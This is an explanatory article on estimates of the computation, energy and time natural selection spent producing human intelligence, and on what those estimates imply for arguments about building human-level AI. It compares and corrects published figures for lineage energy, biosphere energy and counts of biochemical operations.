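# How much computation, energy and time natural selection needed to produce human intelligence

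## What is being estimated, and why people want the number

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common from one generation to the next. Over nearly four billion years, it led from single cells to the human brain in one lineage. Since the 1970s, a few computer scientists, roboticists and philosophers have treated that history as a kind of computation and asked how many organisms lived and died, how many chemical steps or nerve signals their lives contained, and how much energy they used. The published answers range from about 1e30 (a 1 followed by thirty zeros) to about 1e60. Much of this spread of thirty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, comes from people counting different things.

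### Selection as a search

A search process is any procedure that generates candidates, tests them and uses the results to choose the next candidates. Someone who guesses padlock codes at random isn't searching in this sense, because a wrong guess has no effect on the next one.

In nature the candidates are genomes. A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a long chain of chemical units called bases. There are four kinds of base, so each can carry two bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. New candidates arise through mutation, which is a change in the DNA, often a copying error, and in many species also through sex, which mixes two parents' genomes. Each organism's life tests its genome and counts as one fitness evaluation, where fitness means how many surviving offspring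 a genome tends to leave. The update happens through reproduction, as genomes that leave more offspring make up a larger share of the next generation and so receive most of the next mutations.

The analogy with an engineer's search is loose in one respect, because natural selection has no target. Palermo (2020, *Book Review*), reviewing the physicist Eric Baum's 2004 book *What Is Thought?*, asks whether humans or ants are fitter, given that there are roughly 1e16 ants. The question has no good answer. Selection favored intelligence only where it happened to raise the number of offspring, so "the search for human intelligence" refers to a result of the process rather than a goal.

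Still, the updating matters a great deal, as a calculation of Baum's that Palermo quotes illustrates. Baum very roughly guessed that 1e35 creatures lived in the course of the exploration that led to humans. If each had been a blind guess at a string of bits, 1e35 guesses would have been enough to try only the strings up to about 115 bits long. Baum put the useful content of human DNA at about 80 million bits, and the number of possible strings of that length has some 24 million digits, far too many to try them all. But a method that needed only n^4 trials to find a good string of n bits would need about 4e31 trials for 80 million bits (Baum rounds this up to 1e32), which is well below 1e35.

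The margin depends on counting only 80 million bits. With the full 6 billion, the same formula gives about 1e39 trials, some ten thousand times more than the number of creatures Baum allowed for. The margin also depends on n^4, which Baum assumed rather than derived from biology. The calculation does establish that selection can't have worked by brute force.

Two mechanisms help to explain the saving. The first is hill climbing, which changes a small part of a working design and keeps the change if the design does better. Since everything else stays fixed, the test shows the effect of that particular change. The second is building in stages. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) pointed out that finding the best assembly of parts usually takes a number of trials exponential in the number of parts, whereas designing subassemblies first makes the effort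 grow only linearly with the number of stages. A hundred parts with two options each have about 1e30 possible combinations. Designing them in ten stages of ten parts takes 10 × 1,024 trials, or about ten thousand, plus a small extra term for overall planning. The result is less efficient than the best possible design, and the method works only if the intermediate stages are worth keeping in their own right.

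### Who wanted the number

Moravec came to the subject because he was disappointed by progress in artificial intelligence (AI). He attributed the slow progress largely to computers being about a million times less powerful than a human-scale nervous system, and he used natural history to argue that the problem was otherwise manageable. Vertebrates and molluscs both include intelligent species, yet their common ancestor was something like a hydra with a primitive nerve net. He thought birds were a further case. If intelligence had appeared several times through trial and error, he argued, it need not be so hard to construct. He compared it to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. His *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) argues that if a thing evolved naturally, designing an equally good one is not impossibly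 difficult.

Moravec's factor of a million compares a computer with one nervous system. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Moravec (1998) later wrote that computers' capacity had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution. Neither figure is an estimate of the search that produced the nervous system. People have long confused these quantities.

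The main objection is that artificial intelligence was short of ideas rather than processing power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply in the archive of Stanford's AI laboratory, expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would suffice even with a billion times the processing power, and suggests that existing computers might be enough if they were programmed well. But a large enough search can be a way to find ideas that nobody has had, so people stayed interested in the size of natural selection's search.

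In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence, that if evolution did so then we can produce AI before long, and that, absent defeaters, there will therefore be AI. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "defeaters" he meant obstacles such as disasters or a decision not to proceed. Evolution needed no forethought, so people, who have it, should in principle be much faster. He claimed only a prima facie case, and noted that evolution might have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

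None of this requires a number, but Baum used one to dismiss direct simulation of evolution as hopeless. In *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, a short paper on program design, Baum (2008) argued that evolution ran through some 1e44 creatures, and that each would take a lot of computation to simulate because it interacted with the real world. He took that figure from another author, and it is a billion times larger than the one in his own book.

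Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, was more hopeful. According to *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), he conceded that evolution's full resources are far out of reach but argued that people could repeat the relevant progress with much less, since nervous systems are under a billion years old and the chemistry before them is irrelevant. Baum argued that some of the relevant work came earlier, in the organisation of the genome, which made later searching more productive. They disagree about when to start counting, and the choice changes the total by many orders of magnitude.

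### Two arguments, only one of which needs the figure

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noticed that the evolutionary case for AI is really a pair of arguments with a shared beginning. What they call the argument from problem difficulty goes like this:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
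4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

The conclusion is that they will. "Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so most planets with life end up with intelligence too. In the opposite case, workable designs are so rare that perhaps one planet with life in 10^1000 produces intelligence. The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth can't settle which case is ours, because in both cases intelligent observers exist only on planets where it evolved.

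Shulman and Bostrom accept the first and last premises but have doubts about the middle two. Premise 3 is unsupported unless there is enough independent reason to think that engineers are good at finding clever designs. But if there is enough, the argument no longer needs evolution, because engineers that clever would solve even a problem that was extremely hard for evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps premises 1 and 2 and replaces the rest with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the selection that took place in our evolutionary past. If so, running evolutionary or genetic algorithms, which are programs that mutate, test and select candidate solutions, should produce results comparable to nature's, including human-level intelligence. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, an essay that lists popular recipes for building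 a mind, includes a blunt version, which says that natural selection is the only method known to work, so we should gather a huge amount of computing power.

The number is indispensable here, and so is care with units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on a computer, and FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such steps per second. The fastest supercomputer when Shulman and Bostrom wrote ran at about 1e16 FLOP/s, so in a year, which has about 3e7 seconds, it could perform about 3e23 FLOP. They estimated that simulating the nervous systems of the past billion years would take 1e31 to 1e44 FLOP/s. Their estimate is a rate because they assumed that the whole run had to finish in one year. The corresponding total is about 3e38 to 3e51 FLOP. If the run could take ten years, the required rate would fall tenfold, but the total would not change. Comparing their range with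 another author's total therefore introduces an error of more than seven orders of magnitude, even if both estimates make the same assumptions about biology.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the hardware claim fails for a straightforward simulation, even after another century of hardware progress, and that the argument therefore depends on how far engineers could shrink the search. They then returned to the argument from problem difficulty, which a large figure weakens much less, because a search can require a lot of computation and still be non-hard if it reliably succeeds.

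### Three questions behind one number

A figure for "the computation of evolution" may answer any of three questions.

The number can describe what evolution actually did, measured in organisms, generations, chemical reactions or joules. That quantity has a true value, even if nobody knows it well. Baum's figure of 1e35 creatures is an attempt to estimate it.

The computation needed to rerun evolution faithfully depends on how much detail the programmer reproduces. A rerun has to simulate the physical environment, which nature already had, and simulating every particle correctly would be infeasible. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) estimated the energy a rerun would need. He multiplied a starting energy figure by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to account for population sizes, generations, species and repeated runs. The result was 100,000 exajoules (1e23 joules), or about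 200 years of human energy use at the 2010 rate. He thought the exercise was worthwhile because it forces people to think about the energy used as species evolve in response to one another.

The quantity that matters most for forecasting AI is the least computation a search would need to produce human-level intelligence, and nobody has a way to calculate it. An engineer could skip some of what natural selection had to do. Computers run on electricity, so the search doesn't have to evolve the cell's energy chemistry. An engineer can also replace whole lifetimes with short tests, and reward reasoning directly instead of waiting for it to lead to more offspring. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

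If rerunning evolution on a computer would work, the most efficient search for intelligence would need at most as much computation as the rerun. The rerun doesn't set a similar limit on how much computation evolution itself performed. Even careful writers confuse the rerun with the history. Shulman and Bostrom derive their range as the computation needed to simulate neurons on a computer, but a few paragraphs later they describe it as the number of neural computations performed in our evolutionary past. Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so the FLOP count depends on the model used to simulate them.

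### A thousand bacteria for a day

A small case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a flask holds a thousand bacteria that divide once an hour, and a flow of liquid washes out half the cells after each division so that the population stays at a thousand. With round values typical of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, one day in the flask comes to:

| Unit | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generations | 24 | one division an hour |
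| New mutations | about 24 | one per thousand genome copies |
| Fitness evaluations (lives) | 24,000 | a thousand per generation |
| DNA bases copied | about 2e11 | 9 million new bases per copy |
| Energy | about 1e-4 joules | a trillionth of a watt per cell |
| Neural computation | 0 | no neurons |

Every row is a correct measure of how much evolution did in the flask. There were a thousand times as many lives as mutations, so most lives re-tested a genome that was already in the flask.

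The computation needed for a rerun also depends on what the programmer already knows. A program that stored only the mutations and picked survivors at random, weighted by fitness, might need a million FLOP for the entire day. But the programmer would have to know beforehand how each mutation affects survival, which in nature is tested by whether the bacteria survive. Without that knowledge, the program has to simulate cells, and the computation needed depends on how detailed the simulation is.

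If a thousand roundworms with 302 neurons each replace the bacteria, the neural row is no longer zero. At 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, which Shulman and Bostrom give for an extremely simple model, simulating the worms' nervous systems for the day takes about 3e13 FLOP. With the electrically realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the same worms doing the same things takes about 3e16 FLOP.

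An estimate for the real history starts with time and energy, because rocks and sunlight constrain them whatever one believes about computation. The next step is to count chemical or neural operations from population sizes and lifespans. Physics can be used to check that count, since erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat and the biosphere had limited energy. The next questions are how much information selection put into the genome, how much of the activity was wasted as far as intelligence is concerned, and how lucky Earth was. Forecasts of AI come last because every error in the earlier steps carries over into them.

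## Add up the time, the generations and the energy

Time is the best-known input. Every organism alive today descends from one ancestral population, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), which *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* dates to about 4.2 billion years ago (range 4.09 to 4.33 billion). The date comes from a molecular clock. Differences between gene sequences build up over time, and biologists use fossils of known age to convert them into years.

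Molecular clocks are unreliable this far back. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* dates the same ancestor to 3.6 to 4.2 billion years ago using 381 genes, but to about 7 billion years ago, before the Earth formed, using only the genes for the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. Crockford, an earth scientist, estimates that the first cells appeared at least 3.8 billion years ago. A round figure of 4 billion years is therefore probably right to within 10 or 15 per cent, and it is by far the most secure input. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and our line split from that of the chimpanzees about 6 million years ago.

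LUCA seems to have had a genome of at least 2.5 million bases, coding for about 2,600 proteins, which is comparable to a modern bacterium's. The impact that formed the Moon happened about 4.52 billion years ago. If no life survived it, a genome of that size evolved from chemistry in a few hundred million years. This matters for the dispute over when to start counting, because some of the early evolution of genome organisation that Baum wanted to count probably happened in that period. The estimates leave the period out because nobody has population or energy figures for it.

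### Following one line of ancestors

A lineage count adds up only what happened in the populations of our direct ancestors, while a biosphere count includes all life on Earth. In *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*, Winfield estimated energy both ways, using the lineage count as a lower bound and the biosphere count as an upper bound. He wanted to show that evolving complex artificial intelligence would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

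For the lower bound, he took the common ancestors that Richard Dawkins describes in *The Ancestor's Tale* and grouped them into seven stages. For each stage he estimated how much energy an individual used in a day, how old it was when it reproduced and how many individuals were alive at once. The total energy used in a stage is the energy one individual used up to reproduction, times the number of generations, times the population.

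A hominid using 8,500 kilojoules a day for the 15 years to reproduction uses about 46.5 million kilojoules. Six million years contain 400,000 generations of that length, and 1,000 individuals in each makes 400 million lives. The hominid stage therefore used 1.86e16 kilojoules, or 18.6 exajoules (EJ, 1e18 joules). Winfield's table lists 186.15 EJ, ten times as much.

All seven stages show the same discrepancy:

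| Stage | Energy per individual (kJ a day) | Age at reproduction (years) | Duration (million years) | Population | Winfield's total (EJ) | Recomputed (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hominids | 8,500 | 15 | 6 | 1,000 | 186 | 18.6 |
| Primates | 4,000 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 292 | 29.2 |
| Mammals | 1,000 | 0.2 | 150 | 10,000 | 5,475 | 547.5 |
| Land vertebrates | 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
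| Sea vertebrates | 100 | 1 | 200 | 10,000 | 730 | 73 |
| Multi-celled organisms | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 365 | 36.5 |
| Single-celled organisms | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 3,000 | 100 million | 109 | 10.9 |
| Sum | | | 3,676 | | 7,887 | 789 |

Winfield's total has the right digits, but the decimal point is one place off, likely because of a slip in converting kilojoules to exajoules. His 2014 summary for general readers, Robohub's *What would be the energy cost of artificially evolving human-equivalent AI?*, correctly converts 1e14 kilojoules to 0.1 EJ. His inputs give a lower bound of about 790 EJ, but he rounded his sum to 8,000 EJ, and Elektor's *Is Energy Cost The Limiting Factor To Creating Artificial Intelligence?* repeated that number. Humanity used about 539 EJ of primary energy in 2010, so the corrected bound equals roughly a year and a half of human energy use at that rate, rather than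 almost fifteen years.

The age at reproduction doesn't affect these energy totals, which are power per individual times population times duration. A population of a thousand hominids uses the same energy over a million years whether a generation lasts 15 years or 30, because doubling the length of a generation halves the number of generations.

### Checking the inputs

The hominid entry works out at 98 watts, which is consistent with the figure of about 100 watts for a human in *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025), a physics paper on how living things process information.

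The entry for single-celled organisms is badly wrong. It comes to about 1.2e-6 watts per cell. Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues (2023), in *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components*, compiled more than 10,000 measurements of metabolic rate from over 2,900 species and fitted a curve to the resting rates:

power in watts = 0.0104 × (grams of carbon in the organism)^0.95

A bacterium with 1e-13 grams of carbon would use about 5e-15 watts on this curve, so Winfield's entry is some 250 million times too high. Most of the measured species are animals, and individual species scatter around the curve by a factor of five or so, but neither problem could explain an error of eight orders of magnitude. Even a bacterium that divides every hour uses only around a trillionth of a watt, a million times less than Winfield's entry. The entry matches a figure elsewhere in his paper, 0.004 joules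 an hour for an organism that weighs one milligram, about as much as a fruit fly.

This error hardly changes the sum, because single cells contribute only 11 EJ to it. The population sizes matter much more, and Winfield says he guessed some of them. His hundred million bacteria are roughly the number in a glass of seawater. Shulman and Bostrom cite 4e30 to 6e30 prokaryotes (bacteria and similarly simple cells) alive today, and it is hard to see why our ancestors would have been such a tiny share of all prokaryotes for three billion years.

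Winfield kept the numbers small because he thought that an ancestor of limited size and mobility could reach only a limited breeding group. But selection works across a population larger than a single breeding group. If a few individuals move between neighbouring groups in each generation, a useful mutation in one group can eventually spread to all of them. The genetic diversity of living people suggests a long-term breeding population of around 10,000, ten times Winfield's figure, and the number of individuals alive would have been larger. Shulman and Bostrom put the population before agriculture at fewer than 10 million. If it had been 10 million throughout the six million years, the hominid stage alone would come to 186,000 EJ, more than two hundred times the corrected sum for all seven stages.

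The estimate for the mammal stage, which makes up about 70 per cent of the total, may be too high. A mammal that uses 1,000 kilojoules a day is about the size of a cat, but one that reproduces at ten weeks is about the size of a mouse, which uses perhaps a twentieth as much energy. If our ancestors were mouse-sized for most of those 150 million years, the same number of animals would have used less than 30 EJ.

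Metabolic power is nearly proportional to mass across the tree of life, so the energy a population uses depends mostly on its combined weight, however many bodies it is divided into. Errors about body size and population size can therefore partly cancel. Averaged over 3.7 billion years, the corrected figure of 789 EJ is about 6,800 watts, roughly the power of three electric kettles. At the average resting rate that Hoehler and colleagues found, 0.012 watts per gram of carbon, that would support about six tonnes of living matter. The ancestral population almost certainly weighed far more than that on average, so 789 EJ is a safe lower bound but much too low as a best guess.

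### What the starting point changes

Legg would start the count with nervous systems, and Baum would start it earlier. The effect of this choice on the total depends on the unit. With Winfield's inputs and the corrected arithmetic, three possible starting points give:

| Count begins with | Years | Generations | Lives | Energy (EJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.7 billion | 1.1e12 | 1.1e20 | 789 |
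| Multi-celled organisms | 676 million | 1.25e9 | 2.2e13 | 778 |
| The split from chimpanzees | 6 million | 4e5 | 4e8 | 19 |

This estimate uses the start of multi-celled life as a proxy for Legg's starting point. Counting from there instead of from the first cells leaves the total energy almost unchanged but cuts the number of lives by a factor of five million. A bacterium lives very briefly and uses very little energy, so microbes dominate any count of organisms even when they account for little of the energy. With more realistic microbial populations, the early stages would matter for the energy total too.

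The estimate of a trillion single-celled generations is probably too high. Winfield assumed one generation a day, but microbes in nature often grow more slowly. Hoehler and colleagues report that the ocean's photosynthesising plankton replace their own mass about 88 times a year, and they estimate about 2.3 replacements a year for soil life. If each replacement counts as one generation, three billion years contain between about 7 billion and 260 billion generations. That is still far more than the 1.25 billion generations since multi-celled life began.

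A count of the lives in our lineage can also fall far below other estimates. Winfield's inputs imply about 1e20 lives, while Baum guessed that 1e35 creatures took part in the exploration that led to us. Nearly all of this 1e15-fold difference comes from which creatures are counted and how common our ancestors are assumed to have been, rather than from the dates used.

Legg's starting point makes sense for someone who wants to know what an engineer would have to repeat, but it leaves out much of what natural selection did. The first animals with neurons already had genomes in which a small mutation could change a body part without wrecking the whole animal, and earlier selection had produced those genomes. The same objection applies more strongly to starting at the split from chimpanzees. Winfield observes that blood vessels, nervous systems, skeletons and sense organs were in place early,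 and that the features that distinguish modern humans came together in a late burst over the last six million years. A count that covers only this burst leaves out the selection that produced an ape's brain.

### The energy budget of the whole biosphere

For a ceiling on the energy, Winfield used photosynthesis, which supplies nearly all of the biosphere's power. He took a published estimate that photosynthesis now stores about 3,000 EJ a year in living matter, and applied it to the 390 million years since plants spread widely over the land:

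3,000 EJ × 390 million = 1.17e12 EJ

The sea accounts for about half of today's production, so for the preceding three billion years he used 1,500 EJ a year:

1,500 EJ × 3 billion = 4.5e12 EJ

The sum is about 5.7e12 EJ, or 5.7e30 joules. He called it an upper bound because some of the captured energy ended up in oil, gas and other deposits without powering any organism.

Newer figures suggest that it isn't strictly an upper bound. Hoehler and colleagues estimate that photosynthesis captures about 2,800 terawatts of light (a terawatt is 1e12 watts). About a tenth of this, 280 terawatts, becomes chemical energy that organisms can release by respiration. Plants, algae and photosynthetic bacteria use 170 terawatts of it themselves, leaving 110 for all other organisms. Winfield's 3,000 EJ a year is 95 terawatts, so it corresponds to the share for animals, fungi and other microbes. But plants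 and algae evolve too, so a count of the whole biosphere should include the energy they use, which would roughly triple the present rate.

Lloyd and Reilly started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7e17 watts. After reflection and absorption, 1e16 to 1e17 watts remain available to life. Photosynthesis turns 1 to 3 per cent of that into chemical energy, so Lloyd and Reilly use a range of 1e14 to 1e15 watts. Hoehler and colleagues' figure of 280 terawatts falls inside this range, and Winfield's rate is just below it. Over four billion years, the range gives 1.3e13 to 1.3e14 EJ, which is two to about twenty times Winfield's total.

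Lloyd and Reilly assume that life has always used energy at today's rate, which overstates the total. Westall (2025) reports in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that most geological evidence places the start of oxygen-producing photosynthesis between 3.2 and 2.8 billion years ago, though some molecular clocks and geochemical studies point to earlier dates. *Electron Donor Limitation of the Biosphere Before the Origin of Oxygenic Photosynthesis*, by Ward, Rasmussen and Fischer, describes its arrival, and the rise of oxygen about 2.3 billion years ago, as the largest single change in the size of the biosphere since life began. Before oxygen-producing photosynthesis, organisms depended on chemicals from rocks and vents and on older kinds of photosynthesis that make no oxygen. Hoehler and colleagues estimate that the chemical sources would supply only about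 0.035 terawatts today, even if microbes used all of them. Life's first billion years or more therefore probably account for a very small part of its energy use, though they make up at least a quarter of its history.

Winfield's assumption of a constant 1,500 EJ a year is doubtful for a related reason. Fossils and chemical traces become sparser with age, and according to *The chitin raft hypothesis for the colonization of the open ocean*, estimates of production become less certain the further back they go. But even if the sea had produced only a tenth as much as Winfield assumed for those three billion years, his total would fall only by a factor of three and a half, to 1.6e12 EJ. A range of 1e12 to 1e14 EJ seems fair for the biosphere count, which makes it much less uncertain than the lineage count.

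### Why the two counts are so far apart

Winfield's upper bound is about seven billion times the corrected lower bound, a gap of nearly ten orders of magnitude. The misplaced decimal point had made the gap appear to be nearly nine orders of magnitude.

Better population estimates would close some of the gap. Suppose that while our ancestors were single cells, a million equally successful species lived in the sea, and our ancestors' species received one millionth of the energy that Winfield assigns to the sea. That species would have used 4.5 million EJ, more than five thousand times the whole corrected lower bound. The lineage is also harder to define at this stage, because bacteria pick up genes from unrelated species, so a trait that evolved in another lineage could still end up in ours.

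The total depends on which other organisms human evolution needed. Winfield left out each branch of life from the point where it split from ours. He thought this was uncontroversial for starfish and lungfish, but he was less comfortable leaving out the later evolution of insects and plants, since our ancestors ate both and many flowering plants need insects to pollinate them.

Food is the easiest of these dependencies to estimate. As a rule of thumb in ecology, about a tenth of the energy at one step of a food chain reaches the next. An ancestor that ate leaf-eating insects therefore needed plants that had stored about a hundred times the energy it consumed. Multiplying the count for the whole lineage by a hundred gives 79,000 EJ, which still leaves a gap of nearly eight orders of magnitude.

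It is harder to decide whether to count the production of oxygen. Large active animals, including us, need oxygen, and photosynthetic microbes took a very long time to fill the air with it. Their work made the search possible but didn't try out designs for brains. An estimate of the energy used by everything that had to happen first should include that work, but an estimate for the search alone can reasonably leave it out, because a rerun could begin with oxygen already in the air.

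Predators, competitors and parasites are harder to leave out, because they helped determine which of our ancestors survived. Winfield emphasises arms races, in which each species adapts to the others, and niche construction, in which organisms change their own surroundings and those of their neighbours. A beaver's dam, for instance, changes which designs work well for every fish in the stream. He thinks complexity comes from such interactions. Shulman and Bostrom take nearly the opposite view of one arms race, between parasites and immune systems, which they list among the cases where selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence. That race is probably very old, since LUCA seems to have had an early immune system.

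Each view may hold for different species. A predator that hunts by sight selects for better eyes and quicker decisions in its prey, while a gut parasite mostly selects for changes in proteins. But nobody has measured how much of the selection for larger brains came from either source, and Winfield concludes that the share of the biosphere that human evolution required is "something we cannot know".

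He is probably right about the exact share, but we can still lower the upper limit by assuming that only animals mattered, and only during the last billion years. Winfield's rates give 2.1e12 EJ for that period. People and their livestock now use about 5 of the 110 terawatts available to life that doesn't photosynthesise. If all animals together used a similar 5 per cent throughout, they used about 1e11 EJ, which is still a hundred million times the lineage count.

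## Count biochemical operations

Total energy use is a poor guide to how much searching natural selection did, because organisms use energy to keep warm as well as to copy genes. Some researchers have instead counted biochemical operations, which are elementary molecular changes with a biological function, such as adding a base to a new strand of DNA or breaking a chemical bond. Their counts of DNA copies, gene reading and changes in chemical bonds give rates that differ by as much as eight orders of magnitude, and the rate for gene reading is physically impossible.

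### Copies of DNA

The simplest count comes from Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist, who posted it on Quora in 2015. Yampolskiy (2018) quotes it in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, a paper on why nobody has evolved a non-trivial computer program from scratch. Yampolskiy suspected that the main reason was a shortage of computing power, so he needed to know how much evolution had used.

Mahoney assumed 1e31 cells, mostly bacteria, with a million base pairs of DNA each. He had each cell replicate about every million seconds (eleven and a half days) for 3 billion years, or about 1e17 seconds. The sum is:

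1e17 seconds ÷ 1e6 seconds per division = 1e11 generations

1e31 cells × 1e11 generations = 1e42 divisions

1e42 divisions × 1e6 base pairs = 1e48 base pairs copied

He then raised the total to about 1e50 to include the use of genes as well as their copying. To use a gene, a cell transcribes it into RNA, a disposable copy, and then uses the RNA as instructions for joining amino acids into a protein. The factor of a hundred is reasonable, because an *E. coli* cell contains roughly 3 million protein molecules of about 300 amino acids each, so it must join about a billion amino acids before it divides, while it adds only 9 million bases of new DNA.

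Mahoney's figure for the amount of DNA, 1e37 base pairs, also holds up. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) uses half as many prokaryotic cells as Mahoney does, 5e30, but gives each about 3.2 million base pairs, which makes 1.6e37 base pairs.

The division rate is far too high, though, because photosynthesis doesn't supply enough carbon to sustain it. Even if each cell contains only 1e-14 grams of carbon, a tenth of the value used earlier for a bacterium, 1e31 cells contain 100 billion tonnes, about as much as photosynthesis adds to living matter in a year. At Mahoney's rate, the cells would have to build that much new material 32 times a year. Microbes can reuse carbon from dead cells, but they usually breathe out at least half of it each time, so recycling can't do much more than double the supply. With 200 billion tonnes a year, life could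 make at most 2e31 of these small cells annually, or 6e40 in 3 billion years.

Even that figure is high, because it assumes that bacteria get all the carbon that trees and seaweed use, and that productivity was always at today's level. About 1e40 divisions seems more realistic, with about 1e46 base pairs copied. Mahoney's rate of 32 divisions a year is plausible for a microbe, since ocean plankton replace their mass faster than that. But a large share of the world's prokaryotes live deep in sediment and rock, where food is scarce and some cells may go years or centuries between divisions.

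### The reading of genes

Landenmark and colleagues wanted a measure of biodiversity that didn't depend on counting species. They pictured the biosphere as a huge parallel computer, with DNA as its storage and transcription as its processing.

They first estimated the total storage in DNA. For prokaryotes they multiplied the number of cells by an average genome size. For plants they divided the total mass by the mass of a typical cell, then multiplied by an average genome of about 6 billion base pairs. This gave 3.6e31 megabases (millions of base pairs) for plants, 1.6e31 for prokaryotes, and less than 1e30 for animals, fungi, viruses and single-celled eukaryotes together. The total is 5.3e31 megabases, give or take 3.6e31. A separate estimate, which assumed that DNA makes up 3 per cent of the Earth's organic carbon, gave 5.9e31. The plant figure may well be too high, because much plant mass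 is wood, and most wood cells are dead and have lost their DNA.

For the processing speed they used the enzyme that transcribes DNA. Published measurements put it at 18 to 42 bases a second in one case and 100 in another, and they chose 30:

5.3e37 base pairs × 30 bases a second = 1.6e39 bases a second

Over four billion years this rate would give 2e56 operations, a million times more than Mahoney's largest figure. Landenmark and colleagues say the rate assumes that all the DNA in the biosphere is being transcribed at once. Nobody knows the real share. They cite an estimate that *E. coli* transcribes about a quarter of its genes at 37 degrees Celsius, and they expect the share to be much lower in nature. In their abstract they claim only that the speed exceeds 1e24 operations a second, but Yampolskiy includes the higher rate among his estimates of evolution's computing power.

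An energy check shows how much the condition matters. Adding one base to a strand of RNA splits two phosphate bonds, each of which releases about 50 kilojoules per mole in a living cell. A mole is 6e23 molecules, so one base takes about 1.7e-19 joules. This is a round textbook-style value, and it leaves out the cost of making the base in the first place. It is also close to one electron volt (1.6e-19 joules), the unit in which physicists usually give bond energies, and Lloyd and Reilly put covalent bonds, the strong bonds that hold molecules together, at one to three electron volts. The power needed is therefore:

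1.6e39 bases a second × 1.7e-19 joules = 2.7e20 watts

The Earth receives 1.7e17 watts of sunlight, so transcription alone would need about 1,600 times that power. It would need about a million times the 280 terawatts that Hoehler and colleagues estimate living things have available. Even if the figure for energy per base were ten times too high, transcription would still need far more power than sunlight supplies. Using the *E. coli* share would cut the rate to a quarter, which would still need 400 times the sunlight.

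The main problem is the multiplication. Thirty bases a second is the speed of one enzyme moving along the DNA, so multiplying it by the number of base pairs would be right only if every base pair had its own enzyme. That many enzymes wouldn't fit, since each covers tens of bases. A fast-growing *E. coli* has several thousand of these enzymes for 4.6 million base pairs, and only some are working at any moment. A sound count would multiply the speed by the number of working enzymes on Earth, which nobody has measured. The energy budget does set an upper limit of about 1.6e33 bases a second, which living things could transcribe if they spent all 280 terawatts on transcription.

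### Chemical bonds

Lloyd and Reilly avoid this problem by starting with the energy. They wrote their paper after they tried to reproduce a count by the physicist Philip Kurian and got rather different numbers. They define an operation broadly, including making or breaking a bond, absorbing a photon during photosynthesis, copying DNA and the binding of a signalling molecule in the brain.

They take the power that life captures, 1e14 to 1e15 watts, and divide it by the energy of a bond. Hydrogen bonds, which hold the two strands of DNA together, are about ten times weaker than covalent bonds, and the attractions called van der Waals interactions are weaker again. Their range corresponds roughly to between a tenth of an electron volt and one electron volt per operation:

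1e14 watts ÷ 1.6e-19 joules = 6e32 operations a second

1e15 watts ÷ 1.6e-20 joules = 6e34 operations a second

Lloyd and Reilly round these to 1e33 and 1e35. Four billion years contain about 1.3e17 seconds, so they get 1e50 to 1e52 operations over the history of life.

Dividing all the captured power by the energy of a bond assumes that every joule goes into a useful molecular change. For a human body, which runs on about 100 watts, Lloyd and Reilly assume that only 1 to 10 per cent of the power goes directly into operations, because metabolism is inefficient. Applying the same percentages to the whole biosphere would lower their rate to between 6e30 and 6e33 operations a second, and the total to roughly 1e48 to 1e51.

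Their figure for the human body is also higher than their inputs imply. One to ten watts, at 0.1 to 1 electron volt per operation, gives 6e18 to 6e20 operations a second, but they report 1e20 to 1e22. This undermines their remark that one person's cells perform about as many operations as all the world's computers, which they also put at 1e20 to 1e22 a second. The error doesn't affect their total for the biosphere, which they calculated separately.

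A harder problem is that bond energy differs from the energy an operation uses up. When an enzyme breaks one bond and forms another, much of the energy released by forming the new bond can help break the old one. Hydrogen bonds also break and re-form constantly from the random motion of warm molecules, without using any food or sunlight. Whether those changes count depends on what "a biological function" means, and a broad definition could raise the count above Lloyd and Reilly's range.

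The same energy check can be run on all of the rates. Joining an amino acid to a protein costs about four phosphate bonds, twice as much as adding a base to RNA, so the row for Mahoney's larger figure has a range:

| Count | Operations a second | Power needed (terawatts) | Compared with the 280 terawatts available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahoney, DNA copies only | 1e31 | 3.4 | about 1 per cent |
| Mahoney, with RNA and protein | 1e33 | 170 to 330 | 0.6 to 1.2 times |
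| Landenmark and colleagues, transcription | 1.6e39 | 270 million | about a million times |
| Lloyd and Reilly, bonds | 1e33 to 1e35 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.4 to 4 times |

Mahoney's count of DNA copies easily passes the energy check, even though his cells divide far too often, because copying DNA is a small part of what a cell must do to divide. The error starts to show when the check includes proteins, and it is plain in the carbon check, which covers the whole cell.

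### How many operations each creature used

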